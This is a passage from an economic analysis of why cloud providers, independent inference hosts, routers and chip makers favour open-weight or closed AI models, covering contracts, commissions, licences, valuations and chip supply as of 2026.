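Developers can improve their own fallback in the same way. If the developer could earn $4 elsewhere, the platform's share would drop back to $2.00 even with the open model on offer. Anthropic sells through all three large clouds, and OpenAI won the right to do the same when it renegotiated with Microsoft in April. David Berry, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Microsoft and OpenAI both gained from the change. Microsoft could choose the best models on the market, while OpenAI would have to stay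 among the best to attract clouds. The episode supports the bargaining theory, but it offers little evidence that open models in particular changed the terms, because Microsoft's main alternative to OpenAI was Anthropic, whose models are also closed.

### The case for a model few others can sell

In the bargaining argument, an open model is a substitute that limits suppliers' power. Open models do much less to attract customers, who can get the same models elsewhere. Ontiveros and colleagues consider access to the leading closed models the most important difference between platforms, ahead of price, speed or the number of models offered. They estimate that at least 80 to 90% of Bedrock's customers use Anthropic's models, although Bedrock also sells many open ones.

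A closed model also protects the platform's margin. Anthropic sets the price of Claude, so the clouds don't undercut one another on it the way hosts of an open model do. If competition pushed the open model's price in the example from $2.50 to $1.75, the host would earn $0.25 and need ten times the closed model's volume to make the same profit.

The commission a platform earns on a closed model gives it a reason to steer customers to that model even if an open one would meet their needs. The commission can also influence sales staff directly. Microsoft encouraged its Azure salespeople to promote Anthropic's models and counted the sales in their evaluations, according to a press report summarised by GMT8 Press.

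Exclusive distribution rights are rare, and a cloud has to pay for them because a developer that sells through only one cloud gives up customers at the others. In February 2026, OpenAI made Amazon the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI also planned to buy a large amount of capacity on Amazon's chips, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Three clouds, including Amazon's and Google's, sell Claude, so it gives Amazon an advantage over Together AI but little over Google.

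A particular model's advantage also fades quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed 62 leading models on OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026. They calculated each model's share of all spending there from list prices and weekly token counts. Twelve weeks after its launch period, the typical leading model had lost half its share, and after a year it had lost 96%. Newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of what it lost.

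Models lose market share more slowly among buyers who are slow to switch, and OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than most. Because the market grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year, the median leading model still on sale after a year earned roughly as much in dollars as before. Still, a platform that pays for exclusive rights to one model gets an advantage for a few months.

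A platform has more reason to sign a long agreement for a strong developer's future releases than to secure that developer's current best model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single model loses 96% of its value a year, while the ability a developer carries over into its next models loses about 40 to 50%. With open weights, a platform needs no such agreement, because both the platform and its rivals can offer the next strong release from any developer, usually within days.

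The table uses the example's starting point of $2.50 per million tokens on the closed model and $1.00 on the open one.

| Condition | Kind it favours | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Use rises sharply when the price falls | Open | The open model earns more once its volume passes 2.5 times the closed model's |
| The customer's cloud budget is fixed | Open | The platform keeps 40 cents of each dollar instead of 25 |
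| Chips are scarce and the closed model is heavy to run | Open | The open model earns more per server-hour if the closed one produces under 6.4 million tokens |
| Chips are scarce and the platform can raise the developer's rent | Closed | The platform collects a higher rent on top of its commission |
| Many hosts have spare capacity | Closed | An open price of $1.75 leaves the host $0.25 |
| Servers stand idle and the developer has promised minimum payments | Closed | At 30% load the open model earns $0.28 |
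| The open model's developer charges hosts 20% of sales | Closed | The open model earns $0.50 |
| The customer buys other services because of the model | Whichever model brings the customer | $5,000 a month of other services offsets the difference on a billion tokens |
| The platform owns 12% of the closed developer | Closed | $0.54 more per million tokens, plus any rise in the value of the shares |
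| The platform has a closed model of its own | Its own model | $7 per million tokens |
| The platform mainly sells computing | Open | $10 of customer spending pays for $6 of computing instead of $3 |
| The platform is negotiating with a closed developer | Open, as an alternative | The commission on the closed model rises from 25% to 30% |
| Few other platforms can sell a leading closed model | Closed | The model attracts customers whom an open one would not, until a rival overtakes it |

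## The large clouds, partners of closed developers and hosts of open models

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all host open-weight models, and each owns shares in at least one developer of closed models. How much a cloud provider loses when a customer picks an open-weight model over Claude or GPT depends on its contracts with the closed developers, and those contracts changed a great deal in 2026.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, had studied earlier versions of these partnerships. It ordered the companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and its staff published their findings in January 2025. In return for investing, the cloud companies had received shares, a claim on some of the developers' revenue, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity.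 The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The staff worried that such terms would make it harder for a developer to change clouds, and would give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not get.

### Microsoft's new terms with OpenAI

Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was for several years its only cloud provider, according to Foley. Late in 2025 they renegotiated so that OpenAI could become a for-profit business. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud contracts, and OpenAI said it would spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft would keep exclusive access to OpenAI's models until the companies agreed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they had defined only loosely.

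By then OpenAI was already dealing with Microsoft's competitors. In the summer of 2025 it had agreed to run some of its services on Google's cloud, and in February 2026 it signed a large agreement with Amazon. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again, and OpenAI (2026) published the terms the same day.

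| | Before | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's sales through other clouds | Some deals, without Microsoft's formal approval | Any product on any cloud |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |

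New OpenAI products still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft also remains a major shareholder.

Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI, so its cost structure on GPT is the same as that of a host running DeepSeek's models under the MIT licence. On a closed model that sells for $10 per million tokens and costs $3 to run, Microsoft used to pay OpenAI $2 and keep $5, and it now keeps $7.

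Microsoft has few rival sellers of GPT to push the price down, unlike a host of an MIT-licensed open model. However, its GPT licence runs out in 2032, while the MIT licence has no end date. Because the GPT licence is now royalty-free, Microsoft has more reason to promote GPT than it had before.

It also has more reason than other clouds. If Amazon's commission on OpenAI's models resembles the 16% it has taken on Claude, it would earn $1.60 on the same sale. If its contract allows it, Microsoft could cut its price to $8 and still make as much as it did under the old terms.

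A cap changes how OpenAI's payments to Microsoft work. Below the cap, Microsoft gains a little whenever OpenAI earns more. But if OpenAI is growing fast enough to reach the cap before 2030 anyway, an extra sale only means Microsoft receives the same total sooner, and the payments start to look like a debt that OpenAI is paying off. OpenAI disclosed neither the percentage nor the cap, so it is hard to know which case applies. Wes Miller, another analyst at Directions on Microsoft, expects the new terms to distract regulators who had worried about Microsoft locking customers in.

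Microsoft's in-house MAI models, which it has begun using in GitHub Copilot, are also replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in Excel and Outlook. According to The Decoder, customers pay the same price and Microsoft keeps the saving. Microsoft says the smaller MAI model is much cheaper to deploy because it runs on older Nvidia chips, including the H100 and A100. The Decoder reports that the models perform roughly as well as DeepSeek V3.2 on independent tests. Microsoft could have run DeepSeek's model without paying its developer, but it chose its own model for products where it pays for the computing itself. It may have wanted to keep a Chinese model out of its office software, and a company can more easily adapt its own model to its products.

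### What Anthropic owes the three clouds

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to its amended IPO filing of 2 November (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Google's minimum had risen by almost $7 billion in a week.

Anthropic pays only as the clouds deliver the capacity. According to Zinner's reading of the original filing, the agreements run to 2033 with Microsoft and Google and to 2036 with Amazon. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must make up the difference. It can leave any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. It can also cancel the parts of the Microsoft agreement covering capacity Microsoft never delivered.

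Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceXAI is looser. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion there on Nvidia-based capacity, but from early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Most of Anthropic's large customers have even more freedom because they have no long-term contract, and in 2025 two large customers, which Anthropic did not name, each provided 12% of its revenue, according to 龙.

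A guaranteed minimum on computing purchases weakens a cloud's incentive to promote its partner's models. If a customer on Amazon's cloud chooses DeepSeek over Claude, Amazon loses a commission, but Anthropic still owes it the same $110 billion. Claude's growth increases Amazon's revenue from the computing contract only once Anthropic's spending exceeds the minimum. Amazon still has an interest in Anthropic's success, because it is relying on Anthropic to make payments for ten years.

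The commission is small compared with these sums. Clouds handled 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. At the 2025 commission rate, they would have earned about $1.25 billion in that half-year. Amazon's minimum alone averages $11 billion a year. However, Amazon has to pay for chips, buildings and power out of that $11 billion, while a commission costs it little to earn.

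Anthropic also receives much of its customers' money through the clouds. At the end of 2025, customers owed it $909 million, 60% of which was due through Amazon and Google. The clouds have less say as shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, and a founder-controlled company with 50.1% of the general vote. Any influence the clouds have over Anthropic therefore comes from their contracts.

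### Amazon, with a stake in both leading closed developers

Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes. The first $8 billion was in loans that could convert into shares, and $10 billion bought non-voting shares in the second quarter. Converting all of the loans would have taken Amazon past its 12% ownership cap, so $6.2 billion remains as interest-free debt. Zinner reports that when the debt falls due, Amazon may choose to deduct it from money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

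Amazon will invest up to $15 billion more in Anthropic, in steps of $5 billion, each time Anthropic meets a milestone for computing capacity under their agreements. This is a much larger version of the pattern FTC staff described in 2025, in which the cloud provider invests in the developer and the developer buys computing from the provider.

Amazon has gained far more from its Anthropic shares than from selling Anthropic's models. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Amazon's second-quarter report, in which Amazon raised the recorded value of its stake by about $50.5 billion. By the same rough arithmetic, all the clouds together earned less than $1 billion in commissions that quarter. But the gain came from the price that investors paid in Anthropic's funding rounds, and no single customer's choice of model would have changed it. Amazon's executives plainly have reason to think about the stake,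 but its salespeople have little.

Amazon's link with OpenAI is newer. Under their February 2026 agreement, OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Two months later, Microsoft's new terms let OpenAI sell all of its products through Amazon.

Amazon had first offered OpenAI's models on its cloud before that, in August 2025, when OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Microsoft's exclusive access could not stop a rival from hosting weights that anyone could download. Amazon advertised the models as giving ten times as much performance per dollar as a comparable Gemini model and 18 times as much as DeepSeek R1. These were Amazon's own figures, but the advertising is a clear case of a large cloud using an open model to compete with another cloud's closed one.

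Amazon's own closed models have had less success. It released Titan in 2023 and Nova later. In December 2025 Amazon (2025) added four Nova 2 models and a service called Nova Forge, which lets companies build their own version of Nova by mixing their data into an early stage of training. Like open weights, Forge lets customers adapt a model deeply, but they cannot take the model outside Amazon.

### Google, which competes with the developer it finances

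Google's position is the most awkward of the three, because Gemini competes directly with Claude. In March 2026 Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares. It also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more at Anthropic's request until the end of 2030, none of which Anthropic had drawn by the end of June. This further funding depends partly on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, and Google can defer it if Anthropic misses them. Google may also buy up to $10 billion of shares at the public offering price, which would reduce the remaining financing.

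Besides its $121.3 billion minimum, Anthropic has committed to buying further capacity on TPUs, Google's AI chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay several suppliers, including Google, between $125 billion and $150 billion for this capacity. Anthropic excludes this estimate from its table of contractual commitments because the amount depends on delivery, deployment and price.

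Google can therefore earn something from Claude even when the customer buys it from Anthropic directly or through Amazon. OpenAI also rents computing from Google. If Google sold only chips and data centres, it would have little reason to care which developer won.

Google earns far more per token on Gemini than on a partner's model or an open-weight one. Google Cloud hosts other developers' open models, including Muse Spark Open, and Google publishes the weights of its own Gemma family. Gemma models are small, so they compete mainly with cheap models and not with Gemini on difficult, expensive work. Of the three clouds, Google probably has the weakest financial reason to steer a customer towards someone else's large open-weight model, unless it has idle servers or expects the customer to buy other services.

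### Ergo and its licence

Amazon released Ergo at re:Invent, its annual cloud conference. It says it published the weights because customers wanted more control, whether to run the model on their own hardware or to adapt it with their own data. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers had asked in particular for an open-weight model from an American provider. Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026) gives a different reason, that Amazon's closed models had made little impression while competition among open ones was growing. Both explanations can be true, since a company whose closed models sell poorly gives up little by publishing the weights of its next one.

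Amazon released Ergo under its own licence. Anyone may run the model, change it and build it into a product without paying, as KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* (2026) explains. A company needs a separate agreement to sell hosted access to Ergo once its group's revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) calls the terms generous but not open source.

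The threshold counts the whole group's revenue, so Microsoft, Google and the larger independent providers would need Amazon's agreement however little they earned from Ergo. By contrast, any rival can sell DeepSeek's models at any price. Customers get the control that Amazon promised them, and Amazon keeps a say over whether its biggest competitors can sell Ergo. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so few customers will run it on their own machines, and Bedrock is the natural place for most of the others to buy it.

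Ergo's strengths also fit Amazon's other interests. Amazon tested it on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data:

| Model | Kind | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed, current | 85.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed, current | 80.8% |
| Ergo | Open-weight | 65.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, previous | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, previous | 40.8% |

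Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, against 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo does worse on an outside measure, Artificial Analysis' index, where KIberblick reports that it scores 38 to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47. On either measure, Ergo is more likely to take work from Chinese open models and older closed ones than from the best version of Claude, on which Amazon earns a commission.

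Amazon also ties Ergo to its chips. It designed the model together with Trainium3SR, a system that adds a new memory-based chip to Trainium3 for faster inference. According to Millward, Ergo generates more than 400 tokens a second on the ordinary Bedrock service and 2,200 in a "Turbo" mode that runs on the new system. A rival host could get the same weights by agreement with Amazon, but not the same speed without Amazon's hardware.

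### Claude in customers' own data centres

On 2 December, the day after Ergo's release, Amazon and Anthropic made Claude available on customers' own premises. Control over where data goes is one of the main reasons to choose an open-weight model. A bank or government agency whose rules require it to keep certain data on site could not use a closed model that ran only in the cloud.

Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) describes a new service in which the customer provides floor space and electricity, and Amazon installs the chips, networking and storage. Amazon operates this equipment to the same standards as its own data centres. Only that customer, or partners it chooses, can use the machines. Requests and answers stay inside the customer's security perimeter, and neither Amazon nor Anthropic trains models on them. The customer calls Claude through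 the same Bedrock interface as other Bedrock customers. Akbank, a Turkish bank, and Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, are among the organisations that plan to use the service. Google already sells Gemini in a similar form.

Anthropic sets the security requirements, and Amazon meets them by running the system itself. The customer houses a machine it does not control, and cannot copy the weights, change them freely or keep using them after the contract ends, as it could with Ergo. These limits may not matter to a buyer concerned only with where its data is stored, and the service removes the strongest reason for settling for a weaker open model. A buyer worried about an American export order, like the one that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June, would still want the weights.

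Amazon earns money whether customers want to own their model or use Claude in their own environment. It now offers both options and supplies the computing for most of these customers.

### Who signed the July letter

If the clouds' financial interests are as described, their public positions should reflect them. Microsoft signed the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", published on 24 July 2026. Its signatories argued that the United States would lead through a strong open ecosystem that spreads through every industry, and that owning the single best model would not be enough. They also defended distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one, as a legitimate way to build AI. Critics had attacked Chinese developers for doing this, and the Trump administration was reportedly planning action against Chinese open-weight models, which The Decoder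 considers the main reason for the letter's timing.

Besides Meta, Nvidia and Mistral, they included Hugging Face and, according to Caixin, Dell. Most of these companies profit when good models are cheap. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware, Hugging Face distributes the weights, and Mistral publishes its own. Microsoft stands out because it owns a large part of OpenAI, which distillation can hurt.

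Besides arguing for the right model for each task, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had warned that a few AI models could absorb the value of whole industries. The Decoder adds that a market with many models keeps any one laboratory from growing powerful enough to threaten Azure or Windows. This fits the bargaining argument. Microsoft has a royalty-free licence to OpenAI's models, but it will need something to replace it after 2032, and it will get better terms if it can choose among several good models.

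Neither The Decoder nor Caixin names Amazon or Google as a signatory, but both list only a few signatories, so this is weak evidence that the two declined. Two weeks before the letter, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, spoke to Fortune (2026) about companies moving to cheaper open models, and stressed that people want to know what data went into a model. Five months later Amazon published Ergo. Whether or not Amazon signed, it has been about as friendly to open weights as Microsoft, and it has a much larger financial interest in Claude.

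### Sales staff and scarce chips

Signing a letter or adding a model to its catalogue commits a cloud provider to little. All three clouds offered Muse Spark Open on its first day, including Google, which has the least to gain from it. Stronger evidence of commitment would be which models salespeople earn bonuses for selling and which get servers when capacity is short.

The little evidence available on sales incentives concerns Microsoft, which reportedly counted sales of Anthropic's models when it evaluated Azure staff. This suggests that the incentives favor closed models, though it covers only one company and one developer.

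Long contracts matter more than any launch for how clouds allocate chips. Foley reports that Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders reached $625 billion at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, or about $280 billion. The backlogs of all three clouds include Anthropic's minimum commitments, which total $276 billion. Closed developers have therefore reserved a good deal of future capacity before ordinary customers have chosen a model. However, these figures cover many years, and much of the capacity will go to training. They also don't show how a cloud uses the servers it keeps for its own customers.

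Trainium3SR is a small example of this. Capacity is short, Turbo mode is in limited preview, and the first model on it is Amazon's own open-weight Ergo. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on chips and models, promised more capacity in the new year and said Amazon would optimise its partners' models for the system too. Amazon may simply have started with the model it had designed alongside the chip.

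龙 reports that Anthropic, in its draft filing, presented the clouds' sales networks as an advantage that no company could easily build alone. Anthropic also warned investors that the clouds can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this knowledge could affect how much computing they allocate to it and how hard they promote its models.

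## Independent inference providers, routers and chip makers

Independent hosts have a simpler interest in open-weight models than the large clouds do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not let companies such as Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten sell their leading language models, so these hosts depend on open-weight models and versions adapted from them. Some customers bring their own models, but few companies can train a good one from scratch. If nobody published weights, most independent hosts would be left renting out chips by the hour, in competition with the large clouds.

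### Revenue and funding

Fireworks has given the clearest figures. In July 2026 it passed $1 billion in annualised revenue (current sales projected over a year), five times the figure a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks valued at $17.5 billion in latest funding* (2026). Over the same period its traffic grew from 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens a day. Its average revenue per million tokens therefore rose from roughly 3.7 cents to 6.8 cents, even though hosts of identical weights were undercutting one another. Fireworks may have moved to larger models, and some of its revenue comes from reserved machines, but its customers were evidently paying for more than the cheapest tokens. If Sacra's estimate of a 50% gross margin is right, $1 billion in revenue would leave about $500 million a year for salaries, research and profit.

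Together AI reported annual bookings of more than $1.15 billion when it raised $800 million in July (Deutscher, 2026, *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud*). Bookings are the value of signed contracts and can include service not yet delivered, so the figure is not comparable with Fireworks' revenue. Baseten said in June that its revenue had grown 20-fold in a year (Dina, 2026, *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*). Fal, which runs image, video and audio models, doubled its valuation in seven months (Rojas, 2026, *Fal raises $1.3 billion as AI inference startup doubles valuation to $16B*).

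| Host | Valuation at latest announced round | Later talks, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | $17.5 billion (July 2026) | $30 to $40 billion |
| Baseten | $13 billion (June 2026) | $26 to $30 billion |
| Fal | $16 billion (November 2026) | |
| Together AI | $8.3 billion (July 2026) | |

*Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports the Fireworks talks and notes that $40 billion would be 40 times the July revenue figure. That is about twice Anthropic's ratio, though Fireworks' sales have probably grown since July. Baseten's valuation is a range because investors in its round buy shares at two different prices, a structure venture firms have used to raise headline valuations. These valuations reflect investors' expectations and are weak evidence that hosting is profitable today.

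### Selling more than tokens

A host that sells only popular models by the token has to match the price of its cheapest efficient rival unless it offers something more, such as speed. Together's software uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the reply and the large model checks and corrects it. This takes less time than having the large model write the whole reply. Draft models usually become less accurate as customers' requests change, but Together's version adapts to them. The company claims that this speeds up some work by 400%. Rivals can use speculative decoding too, so a lead in speed may not last.

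Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a customer's own data, produces a different product from the original model. Fireworks runs open models for other companies and then helps tune them (Dina, 2026, *Fireworks raises $1.5bn to build specialized intelligence*), and Nexithon Technologies reports that most of its traffic is custom work. Dozens of hosts list GLM 5.3 on OpenRouter, but none lists a version that one retailer has trained on its own records. If the contract lets the retailer take the tuned weights elsewhere, it can still leave, but must set up and test the service again. Interconnects (2026), an AI newsletter, expects most companies to choose an open model that does a particular job well enough and then keep it, because replacing it takes too much effort.

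Dedicated capacity moves the risk of idle servers to the customer. A host that rents the $24-an-hour server from the earlier example to one customer for $36 an hour earns the same margin however much the customer uses it. To bring in $36 an hour by selling tokens at $1.50 per million, the host would have to sell 24 million tokens an hour, keeping the server 67% busy.

Mozilla's developer survey suggests that many companies also need help deploying open models. Open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames more on tooling than on ability. Larger companies get closed models into production more often than small companies do, but they have no such advantage with open models. In the survey, 22% of developers named a lack of specialised support as an obstacle, and 18% named difficulty with fine-tuning. Independent hosts can charge for solving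 these problems even where they earn little from the tokens themselves.

The biggest customers often buy through suppliers they already know. In August 2026 IBM and Together AI signed a multi-year agreement worth $240 million to build inference clusters on IBM's cloud, according to 字母榜's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026). Together offers DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax models, so the agreement could bring Chinese models to corporate buyers who would not approach a start-up. The article does not make clear which company pays the other, and part of the $240 million may be what Together is paying for computing.

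Security failures hurt a host that competes on trust more than one that competes on price. In October, after Together's leak of customer prompts, Fireworks disclosed that an intruder had used Fireworks' internal credentials to access settings in a limited number of customers' test jobs.

### How routers and Hugging Face earn money

A router owns no chips, so it has no idle servers to pay for. OpenRouter adds no markup to a host's price. It charges a fee when customers buy credits, 5.5% on the Standard plan and 8% on the Business plan, according to its billing FAQ. A company that has its own contract with a provider such as Anthropic can also send that traffic through OpenRouter. The first $25,000 a month at list price is free and the fee above that is 5%, so a company with $100,000 of such traffic in a month pays $3,750.

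OpenRouter charges the same percentage fee for open and closed models. A customer who wants only Claude can avoid the fee by buying from Anthropic, but one who changes models often, or wants another host to take over when the first fails, benefits from using OpenRouter. OpenRouter therefore gains from having many models and many hosts, and models with published weights provide both.

OpenRouter still earns far more on expensive models. A 5.5% fee on the sales that Nagle and Yue recorded for one week of September 2025 would have come to about $149,000 from Anthropic's models and $4,200 from DeepSeek's. When a customer moves a fixed amount of work from Claude to DeepSeek, OpenRouter's income from that work falls along with the bill. It benefits from cheap models only if they bring in enough extra use or keep customers from going elsewhere.

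Other routers limit what OpenRouter can charge. LiteLLM is a free program that companies run on their own servers. It had raised only $1.6 million by August 2026 (Marks, *OpenRouter*, 2026), and Netflix, SAP and Stripe itself were using it in April. Running LiteLLM takes more work than calling OpenRouter, but it keeps a company's data out of OpenRouter's cloud. Merge, which sells software integrations, released a rival gateway in March.

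Hugging Face adds no fee for this service, so customers pay the host's own rate, according to its *Inference Providers documentation*. The company sells Team and Enterprise plans that include some inference credit, so routing helps attract subscribers. Since Nvidia bought it in September, Hugging Face does not need to earn much from inference, because its new owner profits when hosts buy more chips.

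### Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter

Stripe announced on 19 August 2026 that it would buy OpenRouter, but neither company gave a price. The *New York Times* reported $7.5 billion and Axios more than $8 billion, mostly in shares, while investors had valued OpenRouter at about $1.3 billion earlier in the year (Dina, 2026, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*). At a 5.5% fee, OpenRouter would have to handle $136 billion of AI spending to collect $7.5 billion, before paying any costs. Stripe must therefore expect either enormous growth or gains outside the fee.

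In *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, Albergotti (2026) argues for the second. If routing becomes a simple search for the cheapest model that is good enough, no router will earn much on each request. Under Stripe, OpenRouter can accept low earnings per request and concentrate on keeping customers. Stripe gives a related reason in its announcement. It already helps businesses collect revenue, and it also wants to help them control their spending on tokens.

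Stripe now has interests on both sides of the sale, because it processes payments for AI developers and OpenRouter helps their customers decide what to buy. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026) reports that Stripe also bought Metronome, which bills customers by usage, in January. Together the businesses could see which models each customer uses, for what work and at what cost. That information would help a developer set its prices. Stripe might also be tempted to send more requests to developers and hosts that buy its other services.

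OpenRouter promises not to favour any model, host or parent company, and to base routing only on what is best for the user. Its earlier owners, who included Nvidia and a venture arm of Google's parent company, also had commercial interests in AI. Outsiders can check part of the promise because OpenRouter publishes each host's price and share of tokens. Most of GLM 5.3's tokens, for example, go to its cheapest endpoints. If traffic began to move towards more expensive hosts that were no faster or more reliable, customers would have reason to suspect the router. They could then leave fairly easily, since other routers exist. Ramp launched one on the day Stripe announced the deal.

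### Why Nvidia pays for open models

Nvidia's largest customers are trying to depend less on it. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to buy large amounts of capacity on them. Fireworks and Together have no chips of their own. Published weights let more companies serve strong models, and each of these companies is a potential buyer of GPUs, directly or through a cloud.

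Nvidia has invested in Fireworks, Together AI and Fal, and some of that money presumably returns as spending on its chips. Bresnick and his co-authors point out that Nvidia also gives companies tools for running open models, including several Chinese ones, on its hardware. They see a conflict with American policy, because data centres full of American chips are helping Chinese models spread abroad. Nvidia, however, still benefits from selling chips to American hosts that run Chinese models.

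Nvidia also develops its own open-weight models, called Nemotron. Gee puts the company's commitment to open-weight models at $26 billion, which would last about 16 months at the rate Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026. That is a large sum, but much less so if Nvidia spreads it over several years.

Gee compares Nvidia's strategy with Intel's in 1995. Intel had about 85% of the processor market and wanted computers to be cheaper so that people would buy more of them. Cutting processor prices would have reduced its margin on nearly every computer sold. It made motherboards instead, and with only about 15% of that market it could push down the price that other makers charged. Nvidia could likewise use Nemotron to lower the price of models without cutting the price of its chips, and it would not need a large share of the model market. The models would have to be good,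 however, because a weak open model puts little pressure on the price of Claude.

Gee also claims, too strongly, that every dollar of profit a closed developer extracts is lost to GPU demand. Anthropic spent about three quarters of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. But much of that computing runs on chips made by Google and Amazon, which is a problem for Nvidia.

Open weights also have a drawback for Nvidia, because anyone can adapt a published model to another maker's chips. GLM 5.3 runs on AMD chips, and DeepSeek has begun serving its models on Huawei chips. If Chinese developers start designing their models for Huawei first, Nvidia will want a strong family of open models designed for its own hardware, which may be another reason it develops Nemotron.

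### Makers of specialised inference chips

Several smaller companies build chips only or mainly for running models. Their designs shorten the time a chip takes to read the weights from memory, which is the delay that makes hosts batch requests. If the memory in the earlier example were ten times as fast, reading the weights would take one millisecond and the best batch size would fall from 200 requests to 20. Each customer would get text ten times as quickly, and the host would need a tenth as many simultaneous customers to fill the chip.

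Such memory has to sit on the chip itself, where there is little room for it. The table shows how many chips are needed just to hold the 552 billion weights of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at one byte each, based on the makers' specifications.

| Chip | Memory | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 7 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 | 13 |
| Groq, first generation | 0.23 GB | 80 | 2,400 |

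Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, so its 13 chips are 13 very large and expensive machines. Groq links many small chips together. SambaNova adds larger, slower memory to the fast memory on the chip, so fewer machines can hold a big model, at some loss of speed. All three suit customers who will pay for quick answers, such as programmers waiting for an agent, but are of little use to a host that processes documents overnight.

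Open weights are especially useful to a new chip maker. It can adapt a published model on its own and sell access by the token, whereas running a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. Groq and Cerebras both run such services, and Marks lists Groq among OpenRouter's hosts. Success can then lead to business with closed developers, as when OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy computing from Cerebras. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder for a reported $20 billion. Amazon's Trainium3SR shows that the large clouds also want their own fast memory.

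### Weights that other companies paid for

Independent hosts sell access to models that other companies spent heavily to develop. 字母榜 observes that as Chinese open-weight models spread, hosts and application companies find more and more ways to earn from them, and the money may never reach the developer. Interconnects raises the possibility that open-weight developers will lack the revenue to keep up with rising research costs. If they stopped releasing models, hosts would lose their supply of new ones.

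If developers stopped releasing open weights, independent hosts would not lose their business immediately, because they could keep serving weights they already hold under a licence like MIT. But Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading model loses nearly all of its market share within a year. Hosts that do mostly custom work would probably last longer, since their customers are slower to switch.

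Training replacements would be hard. Baseten released its own open model, joey-1, in October and charges a cent per million tokens for it, but a leading general model would cost far more to train. Fireworks may have $500 million a year left after serving costs, which is about what Anthropic spent on research computing every nine days in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek's much lower training costs suggest that a host could afford to train a more modest model or keep improving the last good open release.

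Having many suppliers protects hosts better. Gee counts five independent Chinese developers as well as Mistral, and Nvidia, Amazon and Meta can fund open models from their other businesses. Hosts need only a few of these companies to keep releasing models.

A government could still cut off several at once. In July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was considering putting Moonshot, whose Kimi models account for most of American companies' spending on open models, on a trade blacklist. Washington also debated banning open weights over the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

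The strongest American alternatives, Ergo and Muse Spark Open, have licences that require hosts of Fireworks' size to reach an agreement with the developer before offering the models. Hosts may therefore keep their access to models but have to start paying for it. If a developer took 30% of sales, the most that Moonshot has reportedly sought from the large clouds for Kimi K3, a host's gross margin would fall from 50% to 20%.

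## Why developers release weights, and when they stop

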